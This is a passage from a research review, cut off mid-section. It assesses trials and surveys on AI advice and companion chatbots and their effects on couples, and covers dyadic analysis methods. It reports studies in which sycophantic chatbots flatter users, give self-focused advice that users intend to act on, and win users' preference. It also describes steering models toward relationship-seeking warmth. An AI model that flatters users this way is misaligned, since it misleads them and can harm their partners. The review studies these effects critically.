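The trial closest to Nadia's situation is the fourth of five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues. They recruited American adults to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned 1,364 of them to four groups. One group talked to a sycophantic AI, one to a neutral AI, and one to a challenging AI that questioned their views and offered counterarguments, while the fourth had no AI. The researchers asked people in the AI groups to hold 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each over three weeks, on topics they picked from a list of 16. About 84% completed all 12. The AIs were all GPT-4o with different instructions, and none had a record of earlier conversations.

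Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assigned AI and from close friends and family. The preference for friends and family over the AI was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (d = 0.19). By the end of the study, users of the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family.

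The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others (d = −0.03), but the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20). If Nadia reacted the same way, she would spend as many evenings with Tom as before and enjoy them slightly less.

The result on satisfaction is tentative. The researchers had registered satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so they did not plan to rest their main conclusions on it. Three of their four main outcomes (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above the average person) showed no significant difference between sycophantic and neutral AI. Their correction for multiple tests appears to cover comparisons between groups but not the number of outcomes, so the difference in satisfaction could be due to chance.

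The topics also made an effect more likely. Ibrahim and colleagues built them around actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical approval could do real harm. Agreement does no harm on many everyday questions, which would weaken the effect in ordinary use. On the other hand, people may use a chatbot for years, and many chatbots now remember past conversations, which could strengthen it.

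The comparison of 5.51 with 5.70 is between two kinds of AI. People in the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, so they provided no weekly ratings for comparison. The result therefore doesn't show that the sycophantic AI did harm compared with having no chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic AI raised the standard by which people judged others. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and in a statistical analysis this narrowing accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. That is weaker evidence for their explanation than it seems, because one of the two ratings that make up the gap, how well understood people feel by others, is close to a measure of satisfaction with one's social life. Someone who had a miserable week with their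 family would score low on both, whatever the cause. Their extra study on blame found no support for a rival explanation, that flattery turns users against the other person in a conflict.

The sycophantic AI's advice was more self-focused and less prosocial than the advice in the other groups, and its users reported stronger intentions to act on it. This less prominent result may matter more for couples, because advice that favours the seeker and that the seeker is keen to follow could plausibly hurt a partner. The trial did not measure effects on partners.

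### Why people like the flattering version

Two of the shorter studies help explain why people grew to like the sycophantic AI. In the first, 228 people rated how much they would want four kinds of support from someone close to them or from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a real situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI and rated the support they got. The figures are effect sizes.

| Kind of support | Wanted more from a person than from AI | Sycophantic AI rated above neutral AI |
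|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information and new perspectives | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The sycophantic AI did best at the kinds of support that people mainly want from each other, and it was no more informative than the neutral one. In the third study, people expected to need more effort to make a friend or partner understand them, which fits the same pattern.

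In the fifth study, 500 people had a brief conversation with each of the three AIs, without being told which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who preferred it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. If users could choose an AI's style, many would therefore probably choose the sycophantic one.

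### Companion chatbots compared with other activities

Companion chatbots are designed to act as a friend or romantic partner, and many people use them without asking for advice. They matter to couples because people may spend time and share private thoughts with a chatbot that they would otherwise have shared with a partner.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants completed the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, which includes statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone". They also completed an 18-item scale of social health, which covers belonging and satisfaction with the things people do together.

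Neither score differed significantly between the groups. But with 78 people finishing in one group and 77 in the other, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.45, so it would probably have missed an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction in the three-week advice trial. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks (1.95 compared with 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week), but not after three. The chatbot may have made them keener to see people, or it may have left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

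Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether the chatbot had helped or harmed their relationships with family and friends, and the answers provide the most useful finding for a study of couples. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to think it had helped their social lives, with a correlation of 0.71 on the last day. But seeing it as humanlike was not significantly related to scores on the social health scale. Either these users were wrong about the benefit or the scale was too general to detect it. In both cases, asking people whether a chatbot has helped their relationship is a poor substitute for measuring the relationship.

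Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, randomly assigned first-year university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a fellow student they did not know, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot built to be an ideal supportive friend, and some wrote one sentence in a journal. According to the University of British Columbia's account of the study, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 students took part, only those who texted another student were less lonely afterwards on the UCLA scale, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal.

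Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to express empathy back to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks the chats with Sam may have lacked the chance to give support as well as receive it. The researchers also stress that the chatbot eased negative mood and that they found no sign that it made anyone lonelier. Students are surrounded by potential friends, so the result may not hold for isolated older people.

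Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's account of a seminar by Julian De Freitas of Harvard, describes experiments with a different result, in which AI companions eased loneliness as much as interaction with a person did. Differences in when researchers measure loneliness may partly explain the disagreement. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better if you measure their loneliness right after they talk to an AI. Nadia, too, might feel much less alone right after her midnight chat, even if nothing has changed between her and Tom two weeks later.

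Texting with a student is closer than playing a word game to what Nadia would do without AI, but it is still a poor comparison. She would phone her sister, who knows Tom and might remember that Nadia had invited his mother. No trial described here compared AI advice with advice from someone who knows the couple.

### Does a warmer chatbot do more harm or good?

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a bond with its user. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers that pushes the model towards humour, claims of feelings and interest in the user, and added it in different amounts:

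steered activity = normal activity + λ × steering vector

At λ = 1 the model was strongly relationship-seeking, at 0 it behaved normally, and at −1 it was cold and formal. Researchers can therefore study warmth as they would the dose of a drug. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as their model at λ = 0.28.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses and to either emotional or political topics. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health (depression, anxiety and well-being) and another for social health (loneliness and contact with friends and relatives).

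| Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding AI | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional health, in standard deviations | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health, in standard deviations | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future, 0 to 100 | 5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |

The intervals for health are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects of warmth over four weeks. But warmer models made people want more interaction, and users reported feeling sadder when conversations ended, by about six points out of 100. These effects were largest at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest model put some people off.

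After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to four points. An evaluation that stopped after one conversation would have greatly overstated the appeal of these models over repeated use.

Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because over the month they liked the chatbot less but became sadder about parting from it. They estimate that one extra person would fall into this group for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The measure is less clinical than the label suggests. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, and someone can be sorry that a study is ending without depending on the chatbot.

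People who talked about emotional matters for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics (0.06 standard deviations). To see whether this was harm, the researchers compared both groups with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation. The emotional-topics group ended up about level with that group, while the politics group did slightly better, by 0.09. The published interval for the 0.09 figure is 0.08 to 0.25, which is so lopsided that one of the numbers is probably a misprint. The researchers did not randomise people between the two studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways. These results tentatively suggest that a month of confiding in a chatbot was neutral for emotional health, similar to the AI Security Institute's trial, where one session produced no lasting change.

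### Heavy users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT itself by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 981 completed it. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They had personal conversations, practical ones, or whatever they liked. Each of the nine combinations had a group of about 109 people. The trial measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

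*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. By the end of the trial, participants were on average less lonely but also socialised less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change.

Phang and colleagues report better results for voice than for text among people who used the chatbot for similar amounts of time. Comparing people with similar usage partly undoes the randomisation, because the type of chatbot can affect how long people use it. For example, if an engaging voice keeps lonely people talking for half an hour, fewer of them will be left among the voice users who talk for only ten minutes. Those users will then look healthier than the ten-minute text users, even if the voice helped nobody.

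The 10% of participants who used ChatGPT most came to have less contact with other people and became more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the long conversations and the withdrawal. For example, if Nadia and Tom stopped speaking, Nadia would have more free evenings to spend talking to a chatbot.

In a separate analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found that a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional use. Even among heavy users of the voice feature, most rarely or never showed most of the emotional signs the researchers looked for, but a few showed them in over half of their conversations. A trial that recruits ordinary users will include few such people, so the average effect could stay near zero even if the chatbot were straining those few people's relationships.

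### Taking AI away

Researchers can pay some daily AI users to stop, since people who already use AI cannot take part in a trial of what happens when someone starts. The newest of these trials, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers also checked for messages sent from other devices.

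| Two weeks without AI compared with one day | Difference, in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Social support | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The difference in satisfaction fell just short of statistical significance. Time spent working, mood, and broader well-being did not change noticeably. Two weeks after the trial ended, the group that had gone longer without AI was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

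Few of these people had been using ChatGPT as a confidant. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected, and 84% of participants used it mostly for productivity. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small requests for help that also keep people in touch, such as asking a relative for a recipe. They asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed. In 7.7% of the answers, participants mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI. In another 42%, they reported little or no change.

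If this explanation is right, AI could affect Nadia and Tom even if neither ever mentions the other to it, because they might stop asking each other things. A study that examined only conversations about relationships would miss this. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review from July 2026, classed this kind of displacement as documented in some groups but not yet measured as a causal effect across the population. Zhao and colleagues' trial now provides an experimental estimate, though only for people who would give up AI for $40 a week.

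The main weakness is uneven dropout. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, but only 74% of the one-day group did. If the extra people missing from the one-day group had become less lonely than those who stayed, the two-week group would look better than it should. With equal dropout, these people would have made up roughly 13% of the one-day group who finished. To explain the whole effect, they would have to differ from the rest by about 0.7 standard deviations (0.10 ÷ 0.135), which is a lot, but a difference of only about 0.1 would make the result statistically non-significant. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis with weights to correct for dropout, but weights can only correct for characteristics that were recorded.

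Participants also knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, compared with $5.71 for one day. They may have expected to feel more sociable and answered accordingly. But they reported no change in mood, which is some evidence against this, since people giving overly positive answers would probably have done so about mood too.

### Why surveys show lonelier users

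Surveys often find that people who use AI companions are lonelier than people who don't. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most companion users must have had one too.

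A survey taken at one time cannot show whether loneliness or use of an AI companion came first. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, that half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the others use a companion, and that using it makes no one lonelier. There are then 300 users, of whom 100 are lonely, and 700 non-users, of whom 100 are lonely. A third of users are lonely, compared with a seventh of non-users. A reader could wrongly conclude that use leads to loneliness when loneliness leads to use, a problem called reverse causation.

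By following people over time, researchers can check whether chatbot use predicts later changes in loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later changes in use. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more use later, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The answer to the causal question depended partly on which measure they used, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

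Even a clear order of events would not establish cause because, as Folk pointed out to 404 Media, something else in people's lives could make them both use chatbots and feel lonelier. A failing relationship could do this. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less human contact. But a partner moving out that year would also have reduced someone's human contact and well-being, and perhaps led them to talk to a chatbot more. The study corrected statistically for the 63% who did not return, but the correction relies on assumptions about why they left.

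### What a study of couples can use

The trials measured several things that sound close to a relationship. Each of them can stay level or improve while a couple drifts apart.

| Outcome in the trials | How it could mislead in a couple |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | Nadia feels less lonely because she sees more of her sister |
| Time with other people | An evening with Tom counts the same as an evening avoiding him |
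| Number of close friends and relatives | Tom is one person among many |
| Dependence on the chatbot | Nadia could miss the chatbot and still talk to Tom as much as before |
| General well-being | A better job offsets a worse home life |

Satisfaction with social interactions comes closest to what a couple study needs, but it combines the partner with everyone else. If a fifth of Nadia's social contact is with her partner, Tom, and her satisfaction with that fifth drops by one point while the rest stays the same, her overall rating would fall by 0.2 points. That is almost exactly the difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups in the three-week advice trial. The difference could reflect a serious decline in one relationship or a barely noticeable decline in all of them. Asking the same question separately about the partner would distinguish the two.

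The practical lessons from these trials apply better to couples and families than their outcomes do. Most participants will keep up a routine of conversations for several weeks, as 84% did in the advice trial and 89% in the trial of warmth, although the OpenAI trial lost more than half of its recruits. Researchers can vary how a chatbot responds to users without changing the underlying model, and they can include both a neutral version and a group with no chatbot. The group with no chatbot should answer every survey, including the weekly ones. For couples who already rely on AI, a period without it may be the only realistic comparison.

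The statistically significant effects on social life were also small, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.2 with 80% power takes about 400 people in each group, and an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,600. No trial lasted longer than four weeks, so none could have recorded distance like that between Nadia and Tom after four months.

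## What the advice seeker's own report leaves out

Almost every result in these trials comes from the person who used the chatbot. That person writes the account that the AI answers and later judges how things turned out. If a researcher asked Nadia four months later whether the advice had been fair, she would probably judge it against the same incomplete story she had told the chatbot, so her verdict would fit the reply only because both were based on her account.

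*From Content to Strategy* describes an interview with Richard, a blind student whose parents refused to let him go to his grandfather's funeral. He wanted to go, and took their refusal to mean that they saw him as a burden. A chatbot suggested that they feared the grief would overwhelm him and worried about his safety in a crowd. Richard became more willing to talk to them, and said this brought him closer to his family. The chatbot may have been right, but it had no account from his parents, and the researchers interviewed only people who used AI. Only the parents could say why they refused and whether they also felt closer to him.

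Users also can't easily tell whether a reply was balanced. Most of the interviewees said friends and family tend to take their side, and that they went to AI for a neutral view. One, Carina, wanted an objective answer and said "only AI can give me that." But some participants in the sycophancy experiments found flattering replies objective.

### What people say they did

In the AI Security Institute's trial, 59.5% of the people who had talked about hobbies said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Some of them were reporting accurately, because the hobby chatbot did make suggestions, about 0.4 per exchange. Someone who took up a suggested board game could truthfully say yes, but so could someone who had already planned to buy it. Luettgau and colleagues warn that others may have misremembered or given the answer that seemed expected. A yes can therefore come from people the advice influenced,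 people who would have done the same anyway and people who did nothing.

Participants in the trial also rated, on a five-point scale, whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who said they had followed it gave ratings about one point higher than those who had not, and the gap was almost the same for hobby advice (0.98) as for personal advice (1.00). So if Nadia said that acting on the advice about Tom had helped her, she might have said much the same after following advice about a hobby.

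### Crediting or blaming the chatbot

Uswitch, a British price-comparison service, announced in 2026 that wrong advice from chatbots had harmed more than five million Britons, in some cases by damaging a relationship. The figures come from an Opinium survey of 2,000 adults in July, 837 of whom had asked AI for advice. Of those 837, 23% (about 193 people) said a chatbot's advice had "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem", and 21% of that group said the problem was a damaged relationship. That is about 40 people, or 5% of those who had asked for advice.

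People can only guess whether the chatbot was to blame. Nadia would probably answer no, because she still thinks Tom was at fault and so sees nothing wrong with the advice. Someone whose relationship was already failing might answer yes. So the true number could be higher or lower than 40.

The survey also covered far more than relationship advice. Only 9% of the adults had asked AI about family issues and 8% about relationships or dating, while 14% had asked about travel, so some of the damage to relationships could have come from wrong travel advice. The survey didn't measure how often wrong advice from a friend had damaged a relationship, so readers cannot tell whether 5% is a lot.

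In a more encouraging result from Uswitch, 21% of people who had asked AI for advice said they now confided in friends and family more than before, 16% said less and 59% reported no change. These answers have the same weakness, since a new partner or a move to another city can also change how much people confide. The trial that paid ChatGPT users to stop gives much better evidence of how AI affects people's social lives, because it randomly assigned people to stop for a shorter or longer time.

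The American website Marriage.com, which offers its own AI relationship guide, provides less detail about its survey of 1,000 married adults. The headline, *2026 Marriage Survey Finds 64% of Couples Turn to AI Relationship Advice*, is misleading because the 64% had searched online for help with their marriage before talking to their partner, not necessarily using AI. The article gives the share who had used AI for relationship guidance as 44% in one place and "nearly one-third" in another. Its methodology section doesn't include the survey dates, the wording of the questions or how the website found its participants.

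After talking through a relationship issue with AI, 44% of people felt calmer, 41% felt understood and only 5% felt more disconnected. Feeling calmer is a benefit, but it describes only the user's mood. A calmer user might go on to have a good conversation with the other person or not speak to them for three days.

The 5% could also be far too low, because the survey excluded anyone whose marriage had ended. Suppose 100 married people ask an AI about their marriage, 20 come away feeling more disconnected, and 16 of those 20 then divorce. A survey of people who are still married can reach only the other 84, four of whom feel more disconnected. It would find a rate of about 5% when the true rate was 20%. A trial can have the same bias if people stop answering after a breakup.

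### When overall feeling colours the details

People's feelings about a partner can bias their answers even to factual questions, such as how often Tom thanked Nadia last week. Few people keep count, so someone who is happy with a partner may assume that the partner said thank you often. Psychologists call it sentiment override when people's reports of specific behaviour reflect their overall satisfaction more than what happened.

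Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, looked for this pattern in the answers of 2,000 American adults to 206 questions. The questions covered 27 aspects of relationships, including trust, commitment and conflict. The researchers fitted a model that splits each answer into three parts:

answer = loading × overall feeling + narrower themes + everything else

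A question's loading shows how closely answers to it track people's overall feeling about the relationship. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that is associated with that feeling.

| Statement | Loading | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| My partner understands me | 0.89 | 79% |
| My partner often expresses gratitude towards me | 0.87 | 76% |
| We often discuss or consider separating | 0.31 | 10% |
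| My partner hits, shoves or kicks me when we have problems | 0.15 | 2% |

Overall feeling accounted for 73% of the variation that the 206 questions had in common. Answers to the statement about gratitude followed overall feeling almost as closely as answers about being understood did, even though that statement describes something the partner does.

This could create a false result in a trial of AI advice. Suppose a chatbot lowers people's overall feeling about their partners by 0.3 standard deviations, while the partners behave exactly as before. If answers follow the model, ratings of the partners' gratitude would fall by 0.87 × 0.3, or 0.26 standard deviations. The researchers might report that the partners had become less grateful when only the advice seekers' opinion of them had changed. Reports of being hit would change by only about 0.05 standard deviations.

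The pattern may also arise because good things really do occur together, so that people in happy relationships receive more thanks as well as feeling happier. A questionnaire given to one partner on one occasion can't distinguish this from sentiment override. The low loading for violence also doesn't prove that people report it accurately, because those answers were closely related to a narrower negative theme, which included the statement that the relationship is miserable.

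Diaries show that people notice some of what their partners do. *Half Empty and Half Full?* compared partners' reports of compassionate love, meaning care for the other person's good. In its first study, people underestimated how much of it their partner showed, but their estimates partly tracked the partner's own reports. Those who underestimated it more were less satisfied the next day, while their partners' satisfaction did not differ significantly. Nadia's diary might therefore show correctly that Tom was kinder on Tuesday than on Monday, but understate his kindness on both days.

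### When researchers ask both partners

Researchers can check how far one person's account goes by asking the other about the same events. Capinha, Rijo and colleagues (2023), in *Interpartner Agreement on Intimate Partner Violence Reports*, gave the Revised Conflict Tactics Scales to both partners in 268 Portuguese couples, who answered separately. For violence by the man over the past year, 89% of couples agreed on whether there had been a physical assault. On psychological aggression, 74% agreed, but chance alone would have produced about 50%. The usual correction for chance is:

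corrected agreement = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

For psychological aggression, this gives 0.24 ÷ 0.50, or 0.48, about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. Partners agreed much less on how often each kind of violence had happened, scoring between 0.22 and 0.33 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

The 89% for physical assault looks reassuring, but most of those couples agreed that nothing had happened. The published percentages make it possible to reconstruct roughly how many couples gave each pair of answers:

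| | Woman reports an assault by him | Woman reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Man reports assaulting her | 7 | 13 |
| Man reports none | 16 | 232 |

At least one partner reported an assault in 36 couples, but both partners reported one in only seven of those couples. The measured level of agreement depends on how the method estimates agreement by chance. Capinha and colleagues used a method that gives 0.87, which counts as very good agreement. Cohen's kappa, an older method, gives about 0.27 for the numbers in this table. The researchers prefer the first method because kappa can be very low for rare events even when people agree in most cases.

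The researchers conclude that one partner's report could be reliable for whether violence occurred, though not for how often. That is reasonable for estimating how common violence is, because the men's total of 20 is close to the women's total of 23. It is much less reasonable for identifying the couples in which violence occurred, which is necessary for following up someone in danger. The figures may also be too optimistic for the most troubled relationships, since both partners had to agree to take part.

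*Variability and validity of intimate partner violence reporting by couples in Tanzania* also found that partners often disagreed. When women reported a form of violence, between 52% and 87% of their partners denied it, depending on the form. When men reported committing one, between 25% and 60% of the women said they had not experienced it. Researchers therefore can't simply treat one partner's answers as the truth and check the other's against them.

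Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because a treatment can change how people report events as well as what they do. *Can men's violence reporting behavior be improved?* describes a trial with couples in Tanzania, with two intervention groups and a control group. Partners' reports came to agree more closely on three of five acts of physical violence in each intervention group, but on only one in the control group. Advice from a chatbot could have a similar effect. If it taught Nadia to regard Tom's silences as psychological aggression, she would report more aggression even if he were silent no more often. The comparison group wouldn't have learned the new label, so the difference between the groups would look like a change in Tom's behaviour.

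### Therapists who hear one side

Human advisers, like chatbots, can hear about a relationship from only one of the people in it. *Keeping or Ending Commitments, Excerpted from The Ethical Lives of Clients*, from a book by the family therapist William Doherty, describes a woman whose husband had Parkinson's disease and was verbally abusive. At the end of her first session, a young therapist told her that her husband would never change and that she could live with the abuse or get out. She was deeply offended. A counsellor told another client, Jessie, that a "break" might help her. Jessie turned to her priest, who offered to help her get an annulment if the marriage was causing her depression.

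To find out how often this happens, Doherty and his colleague Steven Harris surveyed American clients who had seen a therapist alone about a relationship problem. They asked whether the therapist had said that the partner would never change, had a personality disorder or had bad motives, or had called the relationship beyond repair or recommended leaving. Many clients recalled such statements, and those who recalled more of them tended to report worse relationship outcomes and to have left therapy sooner.

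In a later survey, they and a third researcher put similar questions to 270 people who had been in couple therapy, where the therapist hears both sides. Of these, 40% recalled the therapist making at least one of six undermining statements, and 10% said the therapist had called divorce the best or most realistic option. People who recalled more of these statements tended to report worse relationships after therapy (a correlation of −0.23, or about 5% of the variation). Therapists can evidently be pessimistic even when they hear both partners. The surveys can't show whether hearing both helps, because they covered different people and asked somewhat different questions.

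Both surveys relied on clients' memories. People who have divorced may remember their therapist as gloomier than he was, and a therapist may have been gloomy because the relationship was already failing. Some of the statements may also have been good advice. The most common one in the second survey, which 28% recalled, was a suggestion to try individual therapy instead of couple therapy, which can be sensible when one partner is violent. Researchers who study chatbots can avoid the memory problem by using transcripts, which record exactly what the AI wrote, but they still need another source for what the user left out.

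### Why heavy use does not show benefit

The interviews for *From Content to Strategy* suggest that companies could judge AI advice less accurately by whether users come back than by what users say about it. Participants who found that AI had helped their relationships tended to use it less over time. Jimmy, a 27-year-old car technician, said he had absorbed its lessons and could now handle similar situations on his own. Others cut back because they were afraid of relying on it too much. Most of those who saw little effect on their relationships wanted to keep using it, some for emotional support.

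Suppose a chatbot helps 50 of its 100 users with their relationships, and those 50 go from ten conversations a month to two while the other 50 stay at ten. The chatbot then has 600 conversations a month, and 500 of them, or 83%, are with people whose relationships it hasn't helped. If the company tried to get the first 50 to use the chatbot more again, it would be treating a sign of success as a problem.

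The interviews can't show how common this pattern is. The researchers spoke to only 26 people, 21 of them Chinese, and relied on participants' accounts of how their use had changed. They recruited active users, so they would have missed anyone who had stopped completely. But the sycophancy experiments give a separate reason to distrust usage as a measure of whether the advice helped. People were more inclined to return to the AI that left them less willing to repair a conflict, so someone may use a chatbot more because it flatters them, just as they may use it less because it has helped.

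### What only the advice seeker can report

Some important information can come only from the advice seeker. Coco, a 25-year-old teacher in the same interviews, had lost all her money to a scam while living away from home. When she told her parents, she felt blamed by their reaction. A chatbot suggested that they were probably worried about her, and she later explained her feelings to them, which eased the tension. An observer might have noticed that the family was getting on better, but only Coco could say that she had felt blamed and what had changed her mind.

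Partners may not know there is anything to report. In the Uswitch survey, 17% of British adults said they had told a chatbot something personal that they had never told anyone else. Tom can describe Nadia's three days of silence, but he doesn't know that a chatbot told her he owed her an apology.

The advice seeker's report matters most when the partner has a reason to lie. In the Portuguese couples, 23 women reported an assault, and in about 16 of those couples the man did not report it. A study that counted only the assaults both partners confirmed would have left those women out.

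## Collecting and analysing data from both partners

Tom can tell researchers things Nadia can't, such as how he interpreted her three days of silence and whether he still avoids her four months later. But two questionnaires from one couple usually contain less information than two from strangers, and researchers who overlook this can mistake a chance result for an effect of the advice.

### Why a couple counts as fewer than two people

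Nadia's and Tom's satisfaction scores will tend to be alike. They share a home, had the same quarrel and affect each other's mood, and they may have got together partly because they were similar. Statisticians call such scores non-independent, because one helps to predict the other. Partners can also differ more than two unrelated people would, as *A longitudinal application of the Actor Partner Interdependence Model extended Mediations* notes. For example, if only one of them can have a free evening each week, Tom goes without whenever Nadia takes it.

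The usual measure of likeness is the intraclass correlation, which has the symbol ρ (the Greek letter rho):

ρ = variance between couples ÷ (variance between couples + variance within couples)

If ρ is 0, partners are no more alike than strangers, and if it is 1, they always have the same score. This ratio can't be negative, but the ordinary correlation between partners' scores can, as with the free evenings.

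Gonzalez and Griffin, in *Dyadic Data Analysis*, warn that ignoring the correlation can make a statistical test either too lenient or too strict. Which of these happens depends on what the researchers compare. Suppose a trial gives a shared chatbot to 200 couples and nothing to another 200, then compares the average satisfaction of the 400 people in each group. If one person's score has a variance of σ², the average of two strangers' scores has a variance of σ² ÷ 2. For two partners it is:

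variance of the couple's average = (σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) ÷ 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) ÷ 2

The term 2ρσ² is there because Tom's score tends to be low when Nadia's is, so averaging the two cancels out less of the noise.

| Correlation between partners (ρ) | Variance of the couple's average | Strangers who would give as much information | False positives if researchers ignore ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.35σ² | 2.9 | 2% |
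| 0 | 0.50σ² | 2.0 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.65σ² | 1.5 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.75σ² | 1.3 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.90σ² | 1.1 | 14% |

If partners' outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the 400 people in each group of 200 couples provide about as much information as 267 unrelated people. A test that treats partners as independent would then give a false positive about 11% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

The error goes the other way when researchers compare partners with each other, for example to see whether advice makes Nadia more satisfied than Tom. The difference between two partners' scores has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, this is σ², half the variance for strangers. Researchers who ignored the correlation would overestimate the noise and could miss a real gap.

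### Actor and partner effects

Gonzalez and Griffin say researchers have often avoided the problem of non-independent data by surveying only one member of each couple or averaging the two partners' scores. Both methods produce one score per couple, so the scores are independent, but neither can show how one partner affects the other.

The actor-partner interdependence model keeps both people in the analysis. Suppose researchers ask each partner how many times they consulted a chatbot about the relationship last month, and how satisfied they are with the relationship now. With Nadia as person 1 and Tom as person 2, the model is:

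Y₁ = c₁ + a₁X₁ + p₁X₂ + e₁

Y₂ = c₂ + a₂X₂ + p₂X₁ + e₂

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y₁, Y₂ | Nadia's satisfaction and Tom's satisfaction |
| X₁, X₂ | How many times Nadia consulted a chatbot, and how many times Tom did |
| c₁, c₂ | The satisfaction the model predicts for each of them if neither consulted one |
| a₁, a₂ | Actor effects: the change in a person's satisfaction for each time that same person consulted a chatbot |
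| p₁ | Partner effect on Nadia: the change in her satisfaction for each time Tom consulted one |
| p₂ | Partner effect on Tom: the change in his satisfaction for each time Nadia consulted one |
| e₁, e₂ | Everything else that affects Nadia's satisfaction and Tom's |

If c₂ is 60 and p₂ is −1, the model predicts a score of 55 for a man who never consulted a chatbot but whose partner consulted one five times. The two leftover terms, e₁ and e₂, can be correlated, because a sick child or a burst pipe makes the month worse for both partners. The model estimates that correlation instead of assuming it is zero.

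Actor and partner effects can have opposite signs. In an example from the teaching slides *Actor-Partner Interdependence Model or APIM*, people feel more stressed the more housework they do and less stressed the more their partner does. AI advice would follow the same pattern if it helped advice seekers get their way at their partners' expense.

Outside a randomised trial, these effects are only associations, since Tom's unhappiness could also be what leads Nadia to consult a chatbot.

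### When only one partner gets advice

The standard model requires both partners to have a score on X. In a trial of private advice, researchers randomly give Nadia either AI advice or whatever the comparison arm receives, and they give Tom nothing in either case. X₂ is then zero for every couple, so the terms a₂X₂ and p₁X₂ disappear. Writing T for Nadia's treatment leaves two simpler equations:

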